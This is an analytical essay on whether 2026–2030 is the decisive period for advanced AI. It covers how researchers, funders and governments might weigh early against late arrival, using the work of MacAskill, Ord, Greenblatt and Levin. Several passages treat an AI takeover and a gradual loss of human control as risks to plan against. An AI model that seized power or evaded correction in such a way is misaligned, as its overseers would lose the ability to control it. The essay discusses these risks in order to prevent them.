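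People have also made this kind of claim before. When Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer and unify China, he called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill's paper grew out of a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which lists other times that might have seemed just as decisive, including the Reformation and the two world wars. MacAskill concludes that when our own time seems uniquely important, faulty reasoning is the more likely explanation.

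These examples don't show that people were wrong to think their decisions mattered. Li Si may have been right that the king's next move would matter for a very long time, even if he was wrong about the 10,000 ages. Emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912.

### Choosing a different starting point

In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord objects mainly to the starting probability. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and if either happens, no later century can contain the decisive event. Earlier centuries are therefore more likely than later ones to contain it.

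Ord uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace for events whose probability is unknown. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the chance of it happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for this one. Ord prefers to count by people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance becomes about 1 in 20. (A variant of the rule that he likes better halves both figures.)

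The table shows how much the starting point matters.

| Starting probability | Basis | After evidence with a factor of 3 | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, counting centuries | 0.15% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting people | 14% | 84% |

MacAskill replied that Ord's rule gives very different results depending on when the count begins. If it begins with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, the rule gives a chance of over 20%. He also pointed out that Ord's figures are for a decisive event this century, while his own question is whether we are among the people best placed to do good. A lock-in could happen without anyone now alive being able to affect it.

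Ord answered that if humanity did go extinct next century, nobody would be surprised if this century or the next had been the most influential. He thought MacAskill's method led to too strong a conclusion, because it implies, before anyone has looked at the actual dangers, that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century.

MacAskill later added a note to the post calling his original argument from starting probabilities "very poorly stated" and referring readers to the revised version in his paper. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the revised version assumes a vast number of people will follow us, while many who believe we live at the hinge of history think humanity might soon die out. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the starting probability of being among the million most influential people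 from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is over ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a future in which humanity spreads to the stars.

One in 77,000 is still small, but most of the improbability in Mogensen's example comes from picking a million people out of 7.7 billion, which concerns who has influence rather than when. The chance that this generation matters more than any later one is at least 10%, because the example includes a 10% chance that there will be no later generation.

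### Will later people know better?

MacAskill also argues that people's ability to do good has risen with their knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. Such a person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. If knowledge keeps growing, we should probably pass money on to our descendants too.

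Mogensen notes that this argument implies that our time is the most influential so far, which should also seem improbable by MacAskill's reasoning. He also questions the distinction between spending and investing. For example, MacAskill counts using time to create more altruists as investing, but seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending.

A fast transition makes the argument from knowledge harder to apply. Knowing more later is no help if a small group has already taken power. But a century of progress in a decade would include progress in understanding AI, so someone in 2031 might know far better than someone in 2027 which actions help.

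MacAskill agrees that our time is unusual. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase, and people are more likely to discover a critical technology while they are discovering many. He accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But 2026 to 2030 is only one of the 2,000 five-year periods in 10,000 years.

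### When the important decisions come

Some people suggest defining an AI timeline by when people will make the most important decisions rather than by what AI can do. Such a timeline spreads importance over many years instead of setting a deadline, because the decisions don't all happen when AI reaches a particular milestone.

Some decisions have to be made before advanced AI arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders usually stay in office for years. The American president elected in November 2028 will serve until January 2033. If AI takes over AI research in 2031, voters will have chosen that president more than two years earlier.

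Other decisions come during the change, such as whether to let AI run an army, or whether to trust one AI system to supervise another. Any of these could be the point of no return. People could also pass that point without making a clear decision, by handing over one task at a time until they can no longer take back control.

Many more decisions could come long afterwards, including how to divide up other star systems. People could also postpone some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would give people time to think with AI's help.

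Ryan Greenblatt's estimates put most of the importance after 2032, but they give the earlier years a larger share per year. If his 15% for the time before 2029 falls entirely in 2027 and 2028, those years average 7.5% each. The share falls to about 6% a year in 2029–2032 and 5% a year in 2033–2036. The four years from 2027 to 2030 then hold about 27% of the importance, compared with about 22% for the next four. By these estimates, the coming years are somewhat more important than the ones after them, but they account for less than half of the total.

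### What would make 2026 to 2030 the decisive period

The years from 2026 to 2030 could be unusually decisive in two ways. In the first, AI takes over most AI research before about 2030, and something irreversible follows almost at once. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes what this might look like if AI took over research by the end of 2027. Governments would have adopted little AI and signed no binding international agreements on it. Capabilities would probably rise quickly, which would increase the risk of one company or government gaining an overwhelming lead.

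In the other route, advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, but a decision made before 2031 still determines how it goes. Forethought expects that change to be slower, and governments and companies to be more used to AI by then. They would have many chances to revise early rules, so this route seems much less likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI has a 40% chance of arriving early, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance of an irreversible outcome by the end of 2030. Suppose also that if it arrives later, there is a 10% chance that decisions made before 2031 have already fixed the result. The chance that these years prove decisive is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. Halving the chance of early arrival lowers it to 18%, and halving the chance of a quick irreversible outcome lowers it to 16%. How reversible the results are matters just as much as when AI arrives, though forecasters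 have spent far more effort on the arrival date.

Even if faster progress began very early, much of the change could come after 2030. If progress became ten times as fast at the start of 2029 and stayed that fast, the world would see about 20 years' worth of progress by the end of 2030 and another 80 years' worth over the following eight years.

The "most important century" claim alone would support a much lower figure than 26%. If the decisive five years were equally likely to be any of the 15 five-year periods from 2026 to 2100, the chance that they fall in 2026 to 2030 would be about 7%. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated soon can reasonably give a probability several times higher. A probability above 50% would require confidence that advanced AI will arrive early and that it will quickly lead to a permanent outcome, and the evidence for permanence is mostly informal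 argument.

A period is influential, in MacAskill's sense, only if people can also do something useful to change the outcome. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. He would call that time pivotal but not influential. If nobody can tell in 2027 which safety research or treaties would help, these years could determine much of the future and still be a poor time to spend money on trying to change it.

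## How should plans weigh early arrival against later arrival?

Few people can prepare fully for every possible arrival date, so they have to decide which dates deserve most of their effort. A less likely date can deserve more work than the most likely one if the work would achieve more. For example, if nothing anyone does now could change how things go in 2027, preparing for arrival in 2027 is a waste, however likely that date is.

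### Probability times leverage

A scenario's priority is its probability multiplied by its *leverage*, the expected good that a unit of work would do if that scenario came true. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Early arrival | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Claim if the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Claim if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

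The middle case carries the most weight when early arrival has a 30% chance, but the early case does when that chance is 50%. With these leverages, the early case outweighs the middle case when it is more than 1.2 times as likely.

METR's report on Anthropic led many forecasters to change their probabilities, but it contains little information about leverage. By 2030, people will be able to check whether AI took over AI research in 2027. Leverage is harder to check because nobody will ever know how much good an extra researcher would have done in the futures that didn't happen.

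### Reasons to favour early arrival

Trevor Levin, who writes Multiplier, draws on Ryan Greenblatt's arguments that work matters more if AI arrives soon. Few people are ready for early arrival, so each extra person makes a larger difference. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem, and today's projects will have had time to produce results. Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because people already know which companies and countries are likely to build the systems, roughly how they would do it, and who would be in government, all of which someone preparing for 2040 has to guess.

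Early arrival is probably more dangerous too. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if AI arrives early, 10% in the middle case and 5% if it arrives late. If the probabilities of those three cases are 30%, 40% and 30%, early arrival accounts for 69% of the total risk of disaster.

But extra work doesn't always help more when the risk is higher. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort grows, extra work helps most when the odds are even. On a standard logistic curve, it helps only about a third as much when the chance of success is 10%. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives even odds of disaster for an all-out race, so extra work would be close to its most useful there. Zvi is more pessimistic and says he hasn't seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he's right,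 the most useful work for that scenario is probably anything that delays superintelligence.

Another argument for prioritizing early arrival is that preparation for later arrival can wait. If AI hasn't arrived by 2029, people who prepared for 2027 can start preparing for 2035 with two more years of evidence, but if it arrives in 2027, people who put off preparing can't make up for it later. This is convincing for research that takes a few months, but much less so for anything that grows slowly, such as a new research field or a politician's career, because starting two years late would leave it less developed when AI arrives.

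Levin combines these arguments into one set of weights. He takes Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will come, uses them in place of the probabilities, and multiplies them by rough figures for leverage.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after weighting | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

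This result depends mostly on the threefold multiplier, which Levin adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. He says his figures may be totally wrong. With a multiplier of 1.5, the years before 2029 would get 28%, slightly less than 2029–2032.

### MacAskill and Taylor's reply

In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor published a research note for Forethought that compares three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They look only at leverage, not at how likely each date is.

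They point out that people who want to make AI go well will have more money, staff and knowledge if it arrives later. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so each extra dollar might matter less.

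The more original part of their reply is that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. They write the gain from an action as:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is how good the future would be without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first term covers work that prevents a takeover, and the second covers work that improves the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing a coup by people who control AI.

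MacAskill and Taylor each estimated K₀ by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it in the table. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
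| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prioritize the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

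The published figure for 2045 seems to be a miscalculation. Taylor's four entries multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so the advantage she calculates for 2035 over 2045 should be about 75%, not the 93% in the note. The ranking of the dates doesn't change.

The low value for 2045 depends heavily on China. Taylor thinks a Chinese victory would have about a 50% chance of putting nearly everything under a tiny group's control. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead if AI research is automated by 2027, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Her estimate rises because she thinks China may learn to make advanced chips and may be better at expanding industrial production. Those reasons support expecting a closer race, but some readers doubt that the United States would lose its lead, and 18 years is a long time to forecast either country's politics.

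If China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference, Taylor's value for 2045 would rise to about 0.19. If the chance that people with good values have power also stayed at its 2035 level, her value for 2045 would reach 0.22 and pass her value for 2027. MacAskill and Taylor admit that they could have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

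Their practical advice depends on the kind of work:

- **Experienced researchers and policymakers** who want to prevent a takeover, and can start immediately, should probably focus on early arrival.
- **Funders** with the same aim should lean towards about 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027.
- **People trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided** should tentatively lean towards 2045, because a takeover is less likely to make their work irrelevant.

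The formula is more useful than the estimates, because a 30–50% advantage for 2035 is small compared with how far forecasters moved their probabilities in November. But the 2027 scenario has also become harder to influence since the note came out. Only 13 months of it remain, so there is no longer time to train for a year and then work on it for another.

### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people shouldn't commit to either an early or a late date. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own side is right, and most of them already spread their own forecasts over a wide range of dates. Ord's median is 2038, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

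He sorts Kokotajlo's earlier forecast into American presidential terms to show what a single date would leave out. The probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord expects officials to make two other mistakes. Some will hear that the experts disagree and choose the date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait until the date is clear, by which time it may be too late for anything except crude emergency measures.

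If AI arrives in 2035, the world will be different by then, and there could be new leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and double-digit unemployment caused by AI. Plans for a 2035 arrival should therefore rely less on today's politicians and company heads. They can also include projects that take years to have an effect, such as writing a book or starting an organisation. For example, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined and pledged to donate part of their income.

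Ord calculates that a book that takes five years to have an effect loses only a fifth of its expected value to his one-in-five chance that AI arrives sooner. A quick project would then be the better choice only if it did more than 80% as much good as the book. This assumes that work matters equally in every scenario. If work in the early scenario has three times the leverage, that scenario gets a weight of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, against 0.8 for the rest. The book then loses 43% of its expected value, and has to be 1.75 times as good as a quick project that helps equally in both. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the next, so a book can still be the better choice. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI.

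Ord wrote the essay months before METR's report and doesn't seem to have published a new distribution since. The report should probably move his dates somewhat earlier. If its findings are three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives within five years as in one where it doesn't, his probability of arrival within five years rises from 20% to 43%. If they are only 1.5 times as likely, it rises to 27%. Even 43% leaves more than half of the probability on later dates, and Naam's figures on real work inside AI companies are a reason not to go much higher.

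### Splitting the effort

People usually do the most promising work first, so each extra unit of effort achieves less. Putting everything into the scenario with the largest claim, as the rule seems to recommend, would be right only if the thousandth researcher on a problem achieved as much as the first. This table shows a fixed budget divided between the scenarios from the first example, whose claims are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.18.

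| How returns diminish | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Good done grows with the square root of effort | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Each doubling of effort does the same extra good | 31% | 50% | 19% |

The faster returns diminish, the more evenly a community should spread its work across scenarios. The community's total work matters, so someone choosing what to do next should look for the scenario that currently gets too little. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little for later arrival. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note, also thought the community was neglecting later dates. Levin isn't sure that the community's current mix is far from what his weights imply. The November forecasts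 have probably since pushed more people towards 2027.

A community can achieve this mix without each member splitting their time. Suppose a government official working full-time could do 10 units of good for the early scenario or 4 for the late one, while a student could do 1 or 5. If both split their time equally, they achieve a total of 5.5 units for the early scenario and 4.5 for the late one. If the official works only on the early scenario and the student only on the late one, they achieve 10 and 5. Specializing does more good in both scenarios, even if they agree about when AI will arrive.

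### Should someone train for years or act now?

Levin considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job now and a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027. He assumes the degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that.

If they plan for a single date, the end of 2033, the two choices tie. Starting now gives seven years of work, while the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also equivalent to seven. Under Greenblatt's spread of importance, the degree is slightly better. It covers 45% of the importance, which the 40% boost raises to the equivalent of 63%, compared with 60% for starting now.

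The answer changes if early work has more leverage. If work before 2029 counts three times as much as later work, starting now scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be the better choice. Starting now comes out ahead if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work, so someone can reach Levin's conclusion without accepting his threefold multiplier.

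The calculation also assumes that the person can get a useful job immediately. Someone whose only alternative is an unrelated job gives up almost no useful early work by doing the degree, so the degree is clearly better. A student can also leave halfway through if AI progress speeds up. Levin has taken four years' leave from his master's and doubts that he'll return.

### How fast should a foundation spend?

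A foundation that waits can earn investment returns and find better projects, but its money may become much less useful if AI transforms the world first. In a simple model, each doubling of a year's spending does the same extra good, and money has a constant yearly chance of becoming useless. The foundation should then spend that same percentage of its funds each year. The rate of return doesn't change this percentage, because a higher return makes saving more attractive but also makes the foundation richer, so it can afford to spend more now.

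| Forecast | Yearly chance | First-year spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 20% within five years | 4% | $44 million |
| Greenblatt: 50% by March 2031 | 15% | $150 million |
| Even odds each year from 2027 | 50% | $500 million |

The milestones differ, since Ord's is AI that transforms the world and Greenblatt's is AI that automates AI research.

A foundation that gives the top and bottom rows an even chance should spend only about 8% in the first year, rather than the 27% average of the two, because money it saves could be useful for decades if Ord is right. If work in the early scenario has three times the leverage, the figure rises to about 14%. Broad uncertainty is therefore a reason to spend faster than a normal endowment would, but not to spend everything by the end of 2027.

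Forethought adds that if AI arrives soon, good staff will be scarcer than money, because there won't be time to train people or build new organisations. If progress is slower, it thinks there may be several years in which AI can do a researcher's job and still be safe to use. A foundation could then use AI to do as much research as it could pay for, which is a strong reason to keep money in reserve.

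Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives early, but could fall if it takes longer and there is a slump or new rivals emerge. A foundation that holds such shares would therefore have the most money if AI arrived early, when it had the least time to spend it. It can reduce this problem by selling some of the shares now and paying for staff who could handle much larger grants at short notice.

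### Which rules should a government write first?

Several recent proposals assume that governments have little time. Christiano wants them to start with transparency and shared safety standards and move on to international coordination. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments can stop quickly when it matters more. *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, describes a scenario in which the United States makes only good choices from now until 2040. Its central element is a joint system of AI regulation with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

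Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing expensive policies on guesses about the probability of extinction. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities don't come from any tested method. A government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor explanation.

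A government can avoid much of this problem by starting with rules that make sense over a wide range of probabilities. The table below uses invented costs and benefits. The standby law lets the government halt training only if agreed warning signs appear. These signs appear in 90% of cases where AI is about to arrive early, and in 10% of cases where it isn't.

| Rule | Cost | Benefit if AI arrives early | Worth having if the chance of early arrival is above |
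|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report on their models and admit inspectors | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Standby law | 2, plus 30 if used | 60 if used | 17% |
| Immediate halt | 30 | 60 | 50% |

With a 30% chance of early arrival, the benefit exceeds the cost by 5 for reporting rules and by 4 for the standby law, but falls short of it by 12 for an immediate halt. A minister who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 45% can agree on the reporting rules and the standby law without first settling their disagreement about dates. Normal Tech could fairly reply that the benefits are guesses too, and that doubling the benefit of an immediate halt would make it worthwhile at 25%. But the case for reporting is hard to overturn, since reports also help a government see whether the warning signs are appearing.

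The order also depends on how long each rule takes to set up. Inspectors need training and legal powers, and a treaty with China would need ways to detect cheating. A government that starts this work now loses little if AI arrives in 2040. Detailed rules for AI in particular industries can wait, because nobody yet knows how hospitals or banks will use the systems of 2035.

### When to change course

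Zvi suggests two tests for a plan. It shouldn't assume more time than 2027 allows, and it should still work, or have a fallback, if 2027 passes without the crucial events. A researcher's plan to spend all their savings on one last year of work fails the second test, and so does a campaign that tells the public to expect superintelligence by December. Ord worries that when a well-known date passes uneventfully, people will dismiss everyone concerned about AI, even if the forecasters gave that date much less than a 50% chance.

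People can make fallbacks easier by deciding in advance what would change their plans. An announcement of AGI would be a poor trigger. Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the first nuclear bomb, whose builders could see at once that it had worked. No comparable event would show that a system had become AGI, and a company's claim to have built it wouldn't change what businesses or governments should do. That is persuasive about announcements, but measurements of AI research are more useful. These are possible triggers for mid-2027:

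| Measure | Latest figure | Shift effort towards early arrival | Shift effort towards later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain on Anthropic's capability index | 29 points | Above 40 | Below 20 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Above 60% | Below 40% |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 46% (October 2026) | Above 80% | Below 60% |

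Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, so a share below 40% by then would be clear evidence against that forecast. If OpenAI's agents keep improving at their recent pace, their success rate will be a little above 70% by June, between the two thresholds. One measure could move for reasons that have little to do with research, such as a company changing how it rates its tasks, so it would be sensible to wait for two of the three to move.

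All of these figures come from the companies. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how its base models' perplexity has changed over time, which could become a fourth measure. A government that wants to use such measures as triggers in law will need the right to check the numbers. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that reviewers with more access are better placed to raise the alarm, according to ETV Bharat, and Zvi wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic.

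A trigger is useful only if people can act on it in time. A student can leave a course within weeks, and a foundation with enough staff can double its grants within months, but a government without a standby law could take a year or more to pass one.

If early arrival doesn't happen, planners can apply the original rule again with updated probabilities. The forecaster who gave early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would raise the last two to 0.6 and 0.4 once the early period has passed. With the same leverages as before, their claims become 0.72 and 0.24, so most of the effort should move to the middle case. Someone who spent 2027 preparing for early arrival could have been right to do so but would still need to change plans in 2028.
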